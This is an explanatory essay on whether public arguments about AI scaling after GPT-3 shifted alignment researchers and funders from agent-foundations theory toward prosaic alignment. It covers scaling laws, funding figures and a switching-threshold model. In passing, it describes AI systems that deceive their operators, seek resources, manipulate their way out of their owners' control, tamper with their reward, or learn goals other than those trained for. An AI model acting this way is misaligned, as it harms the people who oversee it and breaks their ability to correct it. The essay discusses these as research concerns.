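# Publicizing AI scaling to steer alignment researchers and funders toward prosaic AI

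## What do scaling, prosaic alignment and agent foundations mean?

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, by far the largest language model at the time. Over the next year and a half, several writers argued in public that bigger models of the same kind might reach general intelligence. One possible benefit was to AI safety, a small field in which some researchers worked on abstract theories of ideal reasoners. If those researchers and their funders came to expect that powerful AI would resemble GPT-3, they might switch to studying systems like it. Whether they did switch, whether the writing was the reason, and whether the change was good are separate questions, although people often treat them as one.

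Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend. A person's timelines are their estimates of when AGI will arrive. An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. Publicizing scaling can create one, because an argument that persuades safety researchers that bigger models will work may also persuade the people who build those models.

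### The scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times the 1.5 billion of its predecessor, GPT-2. The two models have almost the same design. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, which is what a machine performing 10^15 operations per second would do in about ten years.

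GPT-3 surprised people by picking up new tasks from its prompt, the text that a user types in. Until then, the usual way to make a language model translate or answer questions was to train it further on thousands of examples of the task. With GPT-3, a user could write out some 10 to 100 English sentences, each with its French translation, add one more English sentence and let the model continue, without changing its parameters. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning and tried it on tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain. In one, the model had to restore a word whose letters were separated by random punctuation marks or spaces. GPT-3 restored 8% of the words from an instruction alone, 45% after one worked example and 67% after a hundred. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns such a task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training. *Understanding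 the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records that participants at a workshop on such models found it remarkable that these abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and that several expected the trend to continue.

The scaling hypothesis goes much further, claiming that simple neural networks become generally intelligent once they have enough parameters, data and computing power. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay that itself publicized the idea, Gwern Branwen distinguished a strong form from a weak one. According to the strong form, the main thing missing is size, because once somebody has found a design that keeps improving as it grows, training larger copies of it will produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour. According to the weak form, which Gwern attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, AGI will also be very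 large, but researchers must first invent its components piece by piece.

Gwern argues that predicting text well enough requires intelligence, based on the errors that remain as a model improves. Early in training, a model learns letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words tend to go together, then grammar. It still makes mistakes such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or losing track of whether a character is alive. Correcting these seems to require some knowledge of the world, so a model that predicted text as well as people do would need to understand much of what people understand. Gwern admitted to having long found this argument unconvincing, because it shows that a good enough predictor would be intelligent but not that anyone could train one. Training it might take more text than exists, or an absurdly large computer. GPT-3 weakened that doubt because the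 gains from size had still not dwindled, though many people had expected them to by then.

### What the scaling law gives, and what it leaves out

Those gains follow a measured regularity, which is distinct from the hypothesis. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's prediction error from its size, data or training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). The error is measured by the loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of a text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

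Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in size, in data and in compute, so long as none of them became a bottleneck for the others. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Brown and colleagues then followed the compute trend for another two orders of magnitude and saw at most a slight departure from it. Their curve is roughly

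L(C) ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with *L* for the loss and *C* for training compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, *C* is 3,640. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives about 0.675, and 2.57 times 0.675 is 1.73. Gwern also worked the sum for a successor with a thousand times as much compute, which comes to 1.24. The table fills in the steps between. Its last column translates each loss into a more intuitive quantity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a guesser just as uncertain (e raised to the power of the loss, also known as perplexity).

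| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss (nats per token) | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 36,400 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 364,000 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 3,640,000 | 1.24 | 3.5 |

Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by about a tenth, so each such cut takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The formula cannot hold forever, because natural language is partly unpredictable and the loss must level off above zero. Kaplan and colleagues made this point, though they saw no sign of levelling off in their own models. Constants such as 2.57 depend on how text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponent matters more because it determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows, and Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of it, 0.050, was nearly the same.

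Nobody could work out from these numbers what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do, because the loss is an average. Suppose one model guesses at random whether a woman called Janelle is "he" or "she", and another always gets this right. Any reader would notice the difference at once, yet Gwern estimates that it changes the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is another unit for the same quantity, equal to about 0.69 nats). A model can therefore gain a whole skill while its average error barely changes. The formula gives the total reduction in error but not which errors disappear.

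Loss is a poor guide to any particular ability, although across dozens of benchmarks taken together, better prediction went with better performance. GPT-3's arithmetic is a good example. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, could do two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time and got every other kind of sum right less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition. The smooth loss curve did not show where this improvement would happen. The same large model scored below 1% when it had to restore words spelled backwards, a task that looks no harder to a person.

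This was still so in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed the loss as a common measure for comparing developers' models and informing safety standards (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

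Loss also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a system numerically for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among models with public parameters, ability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as ability at the frontier. However, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen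 about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Prosaic AI is AGI built with essentially today's machine-learning methods and no new insight into intelligence. Paul Christiano, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, used the term in November 2016, before GPT-3, when he argued for taking the possibility seriously. He expected reinforcement learning to be the main method, so his argument did not depend on language models. Prosaic alignment is alignment research aimed at prosaic AI.

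The argument needs only a modest probability of prosaic AGI. Christiano put it above 10%, because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that require an understanding of how thinking works. If prosaic AGI did arrive, nobody would know how to align it. Reinforcement learning can train a system to pursue something measurable, such as profit, but there was no method for training it to pursue what people want. He imagined an automated company that maximises its profits. It may do a lot of good while its owners and the law can control it, but they lose that control once it is better than they are at business, lobbying and manipulation.

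Christiano argued that researchers would gain very little by waiting until the shape of AGI is clearer, because prosaic AGI by definition involves no missing insight. They would learn details such as which network design works best, but the alignment proposals of 2016 hardly depended on such details because they were still too vague to write as a program. He added that even in the worst case, where every possible AGI design needs its own alignment method, knowing the right design in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design. If that probability is one in three, researchers who bet on that design lose at most a factor of three.

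There were two more reasons to prioritize this work. First, even if AGI needed some new idea, it would probably still use many current techniques, so research on the prosaic case would partly carry over. Second, Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment research is worth perhaps ten times more if AGI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later, since fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and an early AGI is also more likely to be prosaic.

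Christiano responded at length to some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, who thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He argued that it is very hard to establish that something is impossible, because doing so means ruling out every solution anyone might think of. He added that strong evidence of infeasibility would be valuable, since it would show developers that they could not catch up on safety later and would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe. This seems like a good reason to try, but it doesn't show how likely the attempt is to succeed.

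One problem in prosaic alignment is how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. A common training method has people rate a model's outputs and makes highly rated outputs more likely. Suppose a system designs a particle accelerator and defends the design with physics that no engineer can follow. Supervisors who approve whatever sounds convincing would train the system to sound convincing, but rejecting everything they cannot follow would mean giving up most of what the system could do for them. In Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, a human supervisor would consult several copies of the current AI, and their joint judgement would be used to train the next version. The hope is that this group always remains more capable than the system it trains, and that each version is as well-meaning as the last. Researchers can test parts of this scheme on existing models.

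### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on ideal reasoning, decision-making and goals, most closely associated with MIRI. Its premise is that nobody can make a powerful reasoner reliably safe without first understanding, in general terms, what it means to reason well and pursue a goal.

One problem in agent foundations is logical uncertainty. For example, no computer can reach the googolth (10^100th) decimal digit of pi, so a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at one in ten. Standard probability theory does not permit this answer, because the digit follows from the definition of pi, and the theory assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what one already knows, as though reasoning took no time. The problem is to find rules for the beliefs of a reasoner whose time is limited. Any real AI system faces this limit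 when it predicts the output of a program, possibly its own. A solution would consist of definitions and theorems, and researchers can look for one without a trained network.

Someone can think both kinds of work are worthwhile, but research hours and money are limited, and how to divide them depends a good deal on how likely AGI is to arrive without new insight. In 2016 Christiano would say only that the probability was more than one in ten. Evidence that scaling might suffice is directly relevant to that probability, but it does much less to answer MIRI's worry that nobody could align the resulting AGI. Could saying openly that scaling might suffice move people from problems like the digit of pi to problems like the accelerator?

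## What was the safety field working on before GPT-3?

Writing about scaling could redirect only researchers who weren't already working on aligning prosaic AI, which in 2014 meant nearly everyone in the field. Two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did almost all the work on risks from advanced AI that year. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts their combined spending at $1.75 million. FHI mostly studied long-run strategy. MIRI did most of the technical research and paid little attention to deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks like GPT-3.

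The field then grew quickly. Spending roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016, to about $6.6 million, by which time more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety. *Timeline of AI safety* records that in 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, made AI safety one of its focus areas. It also lists the publication that year of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in machine-learning systems. Dario Amodei, one of the paper's main authors, moved from Google Brain to OpenAI (OpenAI, *Team update August*), and Christiano, a former OpenAI intern, joined full-time (Tang, Clark and Brockman, *Team update*).

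By the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, more than any other technical group. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them newly arrived, while OpenAI had about one and a half and Google Brain about half of one. These company figures are rough guesses from conversations. On these figures, MIRI employed a little over half of the researchers in the four groups, but its share of the money spent on technical work was just under two fifths, partly because companies pay much higher salaries. More than three years before GPT-3, several key researchers had already left nonprofits and universities, including MIRI and FHI, for DeepMind and OpenAI, according to AI Impacts.

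The table gives each group's main work between 2017 and early 2020, with some measure of its size.

| Group | Main work | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Agent foundations, plus private work on new kinds of software | Spent about $1.9 million in 2017, $3.75 million in 2018 and $6.0 million in 2019 |
| OpenAI's safety team | Human feedback, debate, iterated amplification | About 1.5 researchers at the end of 2016 |
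| DeepMind's safety team | Learning goals from human feedback, tests of unsafe behaviour, some theory | 3 to 4 researchers at the end of 2016; three teams in its technical AGI group by December 2019 |
| CHAI | Inferring what people want from what they do | Spent $1.45 million in 2018 and $2.0 million in 2019 |
| FHI | Strategy, governance and some technical work | About $1.2 million on AI strategy in 2016; a $13.4 million grant in 2018, over three years and not only for AI |

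Any such map depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Many academics studied how to interpret trained networks, or how slightly altered inputs fool them, but didn't consider themselves part of this field. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, by Rohin Shah of CHAI, barely covered either subject, mainly because he had not been following them. Counting those academics would make the field look more prosaic than the table does.

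### Alignment research on learned systems

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Jan Leike, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a scoring rule. A person watched about 900 pairs of short clips and picked the better clip in each. One network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward for a second network that controlled the robot. In 2019 OpenAI used the same method, with 5,000 comparisons, to teach GPT-2 to continue a text in a chosen style. Researchers were therefore already training language models with human feedback, the standard example of prosaic alignment, before GPT-3.

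Leike came to this work from theory, having written his doctorate on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run. The Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) traces his move from there to experiments. He then spent four years at DeepMind working on human feedback and on recursive reward modelling, in which smaller trained systems help a person judge the work of a larger one (dates from Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). So at least one researcher moved from ideal agents to learned systems without being prompted by GPT-3. DeepMind's group also continued some theoretical work. Tom Everitt and colleagues, for example, used causal diagrams to work out when an agent would gain by tampering with its own reward.

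In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as another way to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. Two copies of an AI argue for different answers and a person decides who won. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one convincingly, the best strategy is to be honest. Their experiment replaced the person with a weak image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The classifier was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them, with one arguing for the true digit. The result fits the theory, but debaters can mislead a judge with arguments in ways they cannot with pixels.

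OpenAI also tested Christiano's iterated amplification in 2018, on algorithmic puzzles with no human involved. Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit founded that year, ran experiments with people, asking them to break hard questions into small ones that others could answer separately. Producing answers this way seems to have needed extremely large trees of sub-questions, and in 2019 Ought turned to the easier task of judging existing answers. It also tried replacing the people who answered the small questions with GPT-2.

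CHAI wanted machines to infer people's goals instead of pursuing a fixed one. But behaviour reflects mistakes as well as goals. Someone who loses at chess may have played badly while trying to win, or may have been trying to lose. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, working partly at FHI, showed that any behaviour fits any goal unless you make assumptions about people's errors, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Shah and colleagues at CHAI replied in 2019 that inferring goals can still work in practice if the machine assumes people are close to rational, and they had some success in small simulated worlds.

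Nearly all of these projects concerned systems that learn, though most used games, simulated robots or toy puzzles rather than language models. These researchers did not need GPT-3 as a reason to study learned systems, but it could change which ones they studied and how urgent the work seemed.

### The dispute over messy and principled AI

MIRI's researchers worked differently, for reasons they had been debating with Christiano for years. They disagreed with him about whether to align "messy" AGI, which emerges from a search such as training a neural network, or to develop "principled" AGI, which people design from a theory of reasoning comparable to probability theory.

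Both sides agreed that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, that it would by default seek resources and deceive its operators, and that fixing failures one at a time would leave the underlying problem in place.

MIRI argued that one way to make progress on a confusing concept, such as "planning", is to find the algorithm behind it. Minimax, for instance, is an idealised procedure for playing board games in which the player considers each move, assumes the opponent will make the best reply, and chooses the move with the best outcome. Someone who builds a program on minimax can explain why it chooses its moves. If researchers had a similar account of intelligence in general, they could build an AGI that approximated it and would have a reason to expect good behaviour. A neural network trained to predict mathematical results may handle logical uncertainty well enough, but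 its designers don't learn how it does so. Worse, a search for systems that perform well on tests might find one that does so in pursuit of a different goal.

Christiano wanted methods that could direct whatever AI technique works best towards human ends while keeping it competitive. He reasoned that safety researchers are a small minority in AI, so they are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everybody else, and that an aligned system much less capable than its rivals would not protect anyone. He also suspected that good reasoning is as messy as biology and has no neat theory. The success of deep learning supported this view, since the best systems learned their rules rather than being given them by a designer. And an AI that only helps people with what they want in the near term might not require solving the deep problems of decision theory.

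They also disagreed about how to read the lack of progress. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports Christiano's view that many theoretical problems can either be solved within 100 years or be proved impossible, and that there was no good evidence yet for confident pessimism. Yudkowsky made more specific objections to amplification in 2018. He argued that most ways of combining well-behaved systems do not yield a well-behaved whole, and that any loss of alignment grows with each round. He also argued that some problems need one long train of thought, which many short consultations cannot replace, and that the method would be too slow because it needs so much human input.

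The two camps overlapped. Christiano thought theory was needed to explain how simple rules of reasoning carry over to questions that nobody can check. *AI alignment topics*, his undated list of work he wanted to fund, included both ways of looking inside large trained models and the question of whether one could design an aligned AI given a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine more powerful than any real one. In 2019 a team led by Evan Hubinger published a theoretical paper on how training might produce a system with goals that differ from those it was trained for. The paper had co-authors from FHI, OpenAI and MIRI, the home of agent foundations.

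### MIRI's 2018 update

Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, sorted MIRI's research into five categories in *2018 research plans and predictions* (MIRI 2018). One category, embedded world-models, included logical uncertainty and the question of what should happen to an agent's goals when its model of the world turns out to be wrong. Agent foundations was by then only part of MIRI's work. The year before, MIRI (2017) had announced new research directions alongside it in a fundraising post.

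*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described these directions in general terms. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote that staff were building software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Their most ambitious aim was an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters in training. The alternative would be as widely applicable, but people could understand and direct what it produced. Soares did not expect it to sort pictures of cats any time soon, or to compete with existing methods on speed or ease of use.

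This was more experimental than proving theorems, but it was not prosaic alignment. Soares thought that even large improvements in the robustness of current systems would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align. He compared training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who invented birth control. MIRI's research aimed at what he called deconfusion, or learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. For example, students can now reason coherently about infinity, which mathematicians in 1700 could not do. He wanted researchers to become similarly clear about concepts such as "optimization" before anyone built an AGI.

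The update also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless somebody made an explicit decision to release them. Soares gave several reasons:

- A better theory of how to build alignable systems might also help people build more capable ones, and it is hard to tell in advance. Interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors, does nothing to speed up ordinary computation. Probability theory, by contrast, turned out to be central to machine learning.
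- Researchers had been shying away from ideas that might prove dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room.
- Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and few outsiders had found MIRI's earlier ideas useful.

He expected substantial drawbacks. Recruiting would become harder, donors would have less information, and MIRI would get less outside criticism. One regular reviewer of safety charities complained that donors could not tell valuable secrets from a lack of results, and that hiding the best work could make the field look unproductive to newcomers. Defenders pointed out that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work closely even when it was public.

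The policy also makes redirection harder to measure. From late 2018 MIRI published only part of its research, so a fall in agent foundations' share of published alignment work could simply reflect secrecy. Because the new directions were private, outsiders could not tell how MIRI divided its growing budget between them and the older theory.

### Timelines before 2020

The clearest estimate from a funder came in 2016, when Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, after talking to technical advisers, wrote that it was reasonable to put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10%. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone could accept this estimate and still think transformative AI would more likely take 50 years, but Karnofsky considered 10% high enough to act on.

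AI researchers in general gave longer estimates. A 2016 survey run with AI Impacts covered several hundred machine-learning researchers, most of whom did not work on safety. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Katja Grace of AI Impacts separately estimated a 30% chance that computers already matched the human brain at the cost of a human worker, and a 45% chance that they would by 2040, although suitable hardware alone is not enough to make an AGI.

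MIRI gave no collective estimate of when AGI would arrive. Soares wrote in 2018 that many of its researchers considered short timelines at least plausible and that many were somewhat alarmed by recent progress in machine learning. He reported "significant uncertainty and disagreement" within the organisation, but also wrote that haste was essential. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, criticised what she saw as a bias towards short timelines. She argued that funders reward people who promise dramatic results, and that secrecy about dangerous ideas makes claims of imminent AGI hard to check. Her criticism would make little sense if nearly everyone in the field had expected AGI to be far away.

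Researchers' timelines also did not determine whether they preferred theory. Soares was in a hurry but still wanted new foundations, because he thought a messy AGI could not be aligned, however soon it came. Christiano, the best-known advocate of prosaic alignment, had fairly long timelines. In December 2021, a year and a half after GPT-3, he told Filan that he put the chance of AI making people roughly twice as productive at about 25% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

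An AGI that arrives early is more likely to be prosaic. Soares acknowledged this when he wrote that, if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the value of MIRI's research would have to come from applying that research directly to deep-learning systems. But this affects only how theory might be useful. So an essay that convinced a MIRI researcher that scaling would work could leave that person more frightened but no more interested in human feedback.

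### How well the description fits

The agent foundations part of the description "a field focused on long timelines and agent foundations" is fair for technical safety research in 2014, but by 2019 it fit only MIRI. OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI and Ought worked mainly on learned systems or on how people might supervise them, and FHI worked mostly on strategy and governance. The long timelines part fits MIRI badly, and Open Philanthropy had treated AGI within 20 years as a serious possibility since 2016.

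MIRI was still important, particularly to donors. It spent $6.0 million in 2019, twice what CHAI and Ought spent together. MIRI (2019) reported gaining eight research staff in two years, which doubled its research team. Weeks before GPT-3 appeared, MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced its largest grant so far, $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI grant-making, had nevertheless estimated only about a 10% chance that MIRI's work on designing highly reliable agents would prove very helpful. In early 2020, MIRI was receiving more money than any other safety nonprofit, although it was the least interested in systems like GPT-3.

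There were few agent foundations researchers to redirect. If eight new staff doubled MIRI's team, it had about sixteen researchers at the end of 2019, and some of them were writing software instead. A few others pursued similar questions elsewhere. Most of any redirection would therefore have to come from newcomers who chose a different subject or funders who chose different groups.

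## How was open talk about scaling supposed to help safety?

The argument for publicizing scaling was that much of the safety field was preparing for the wrong kind of AI. A commenter made this case under Andy Jones's post *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, writing that a lot of safety work increasingly looked as though it would make a hypothetical kind of AI safe and would do less for the prosaic systems people were building. The commenter acknowledged that worries about the worst case, in which something quite innocent starts improving itself, had shaped much of that work.

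For public writing to put this right, four things had to happen in turn:

1. Someone argues in public that scaling could lead to AGI.
2. Researchers or funders come to think it more likely that AGI will be prosaic.
3. They choose different work, or pay for different work.
4. As a result, more useful alignment research gets done before AGI arrives.

Work can shift toward prosaic alignment when existing researchers switch to it or when newcomers choose it from the start. Newcomers have much less to lose than researchers who would have to switch.

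### Changing what people expect

The people worth reaching with such writing were the small group of theorists, along with newcomers and funders. There is some evidence that talk can change expectations. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a later debate, admitted that their median time to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was either decades or less than ten years, depending on which colleagues they had recently talked to. This is only one person, and a belief that changes so easily can also change back. Switching research subjects takes years to produce results, so it calls for a more stable belief.

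As Soares's case showed, expecting AGI sooner is not enough. The new belief has to be about what kind of AGI it will be.

### When switching pays

If a theorist comes to think prosaic AGI is likely, whether they should switch subjects still depends on how good they would be at the new work. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

Let *p* be the probability that AGI is prosaic, and suppose that research counts only if it fits the AGI that somebody eventually builds. Call the theorist's present output 1 unit a year. Staying with theory is then worth 1 − *p* on average, because theory counts only if AGI is not prosaic. Someone who switches keeps a fraction *k* of their productivity, and the new work counts with probability *p*, so switching is worth *kp*. It pays when

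kp > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + k)

For a researcher who would be equally good at both subjects, *k* is 1 and the threshold is one half. If *k* is 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.6, or 0.625.

Theory would probably keep some value under prosaic AGI, since some of it might apply to trained networks. If it keeps a fraction *t* of its value, staying is worth 1 − *p* + *tp*, and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + *k* − *t*). With *k* at 0.6 and *t* at 0.2, the threshold is about 0.71.

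| Productivity kept after switching (*k*) | Threshold for *p* if theory is worthless under prosaic AGI | Threshold for *p* if theory keeps a fifth of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.556 |
| 0.8 | 0.556 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.833 |

Christiano also expected prosaic work to be of some use if AGI turns out not to be prosaic. If it is worth a fifth of a unit in that case, the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.67.

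Publicity can therefore change beliefs a great deal without changing what anyone works on. If the threshold is 71%, someone who goes from 10% to 60% should stay where they are, while someone who goes from 70% to 75% should switch. An essay's effect on research depends mostly on how many readers were already close to the threshold.

The loss of productivity is probably temporary, so its effect depends on how far away AGI is. Suppose a researcher works at 0.6 of full productivity for two years and at full productivity after that. If AGI is ten years away, average productivity over the period is 0.92 and the threshold, leaving out any residual value of theory, is 0.52. If AGI is three years away, the average is 0.73 and the threshold is 0.58. An essay about scaling may raise *p* but also shorten the reader's timelines, leaving less time to make up for the productivity lost to retraining.

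For a student choosing between two unfamiliar subjects, *k* is close to 1, so a probability a little over one half is enough. Funders are in a similar position because they can redirect money without retraining, and they can also divide it between several approaches. An essay could therefore redirect the field through recruitment even if it changed no theorist's mind. But recruitment isn't automatic either. Jones dropped everything to move into AI safety after GPT-3, and nine months later knew of nobody else who had done so, even among people who had seemed likely to react the same way.

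The figure of 0.6 comes from the discussion under Jones's post. TurnTrout, a commenter responding to the complaint about hypothetical AI, gave four reasons why a researcher might still prioritize work that is not prosaic:

- The researcher may think prosaic alignment is so hopeless that it is better to plan for worlds in which AGI takes a long time, even if it will probably come soon.
- Switching may cut the researcher's productivity for an extended period, say to 0.6 of what it was, and then it is worthwhile only for someone confident enough that AGI will be prosaic.
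- The researcher may disagree about how likely prosaic AGI is.
- There may be no clear projects to start on, which is a bigger obstacle for some people than for others.

Writing about scaling directly addresses only the disagreement about probability. If a theorist thinks prosaic alignment has a tenth of theory's chance of working, *k* is in effect divided by ten. With *k* at 0.6, the threshold becomes 1/1.06, or 0.94, and an essay about GPT-3 is unlikely to raise anyone's probability that high. Paid retraining would do more for people who lack the skills, and someone could address the shortage of projects by publishing some. Another commenter, wassname, suggested creating datasets and public rankings for predicting human preferences, because such benchmarks had helped to focus other areas of machine learning and very few existed for alignment. A list of projects like that might have redirected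 more researchers than another essay about scaling.

### What if the scaling claim is wrong?

So far the calculation has taken the public case to be sound. If it is unsound, raising people's *p* draws them away from work that would have counted. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, divided the enthusiasts' argument into four claims:

- The loss will keep falling as people add compute and data, without any new ideas.
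- It could go on falling until only the true randomness of text remains.
- A model that understood every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities.
- A falling loss makes models smarter quickly enough to matter.

nostalgebraist accepted all of these except the last. If a noticeably smarter model needs ten times as much compute, somebody will soon build it. If it needs 10^100 times as much, nobody ever will, even though the other claims are true. The abilities that matter most might also lie in a final sliver of loss too small to measure.

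The enthusiasts' main evidence was that GPT-3 already seemed much smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist doubted that anyone had measured this properly. On most tasks, GPT-3 prompted with examples did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. So either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed, or its extra size had helped surprisingly little. The examples may not have taught GPT-3 much. Experiments by another writer, janus, suggested that GPT-3 could already translate French, and that the examples mainly showed it that the user wanted a translation.

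nostalgebraist had also read tens of thousands of samples from models of increasing size, many of them from a chatbot that nostalgebraist ran. Larger models went longer between blunders, but the blunders were just as bad. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing. nostalgebraist predicted that future language models would be very useful but "banal", with no kind of intelligence that GPT-2 lacked, and thought they might one day be components of an AGI.

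In reply, janus pointed out that making blunders rarer can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds more than a third of the time, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten. nostalgebraist had not thought of this argument, but noted that writing ordinary text also takes many steps and had improved smoothly. Success rates jump only on tasks where accuracy at each step is passing through the right range. By the time nostalgebraist published the draft, early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, had shown sudden improvements on some tasks at around 100 billion parameters.

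janus turned out to be closer to the truth. Later systems reason far better than GPT-3, though much of that improvement came from stages of training after text prediction. By August 2026, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) could describe the idea that bigger models with more compute get better as the foundation of the entire AI industry, while adding that it is harder in practice than people assume.

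Readers in 2021 did not have this evidence, and it was reasonable for the objection to affect their choices. A reader might have thought the enthusiasts and nostalgebraist were equally likely to be right, and put the chance of prosaic AGI at 80% if the enthusiasts were right and 30% if nostalgebraist was. Their overall probability would then be 55%, below the 62.5% threshold. The 30% is not zero because AGI could be prosaic without being a scaled-up language model, and such a system might still contain a language model.

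Researchers can also be right to bet on existing methods and still pick the wrong ones. One commenter under Jones's post imagined a tiny safety organisation in 2010 that worked on aligning scaled-up versions of that year's best AI designs. Much of its research would have led nowhere, but its early results might have attracted talent and money that it could have redirected to deep learning once that began to outperform other methods. Or the bet might have made the organisation a laughingstock by 2015 and discredited the subject.

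### The same words reach AI companies

Jones's post illustrates the information hazard because it also estimated what a larger model would cost a company. Training GPT-3 had taken an estimated $5 million of compute, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development. Jones wrote that any of them could plausibly spend $1 billion on a model 100 times larger once executives stopped treating language models as blue-sky research and thought about profits.

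Gwern explained in a comment why Google's laboratories had not already done this. Google Brain was too practical for expensive speculation, and DeepMind expected to have to reproduce the brain one module at a time. OpenAI had fewer staff and less secure funding, and was betting, like a startup, on a truth that others had missed. Its rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions", though they could copy the approach fairly easily and at trivial cost.

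Another commenter was unsure this should get much attention. The commenter thought that OpenAI was more altruistic than a typical AI group, and that Gwern had in effect written a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with it. Someone answered that technology executives hardly needed an essay to ask why a competitor had an ability they lacked, especially after OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside users. The reply was that carmakers could easily have thought at any time in the previous 15 years that electric cars were the future, yet they had been very slow to act on it.

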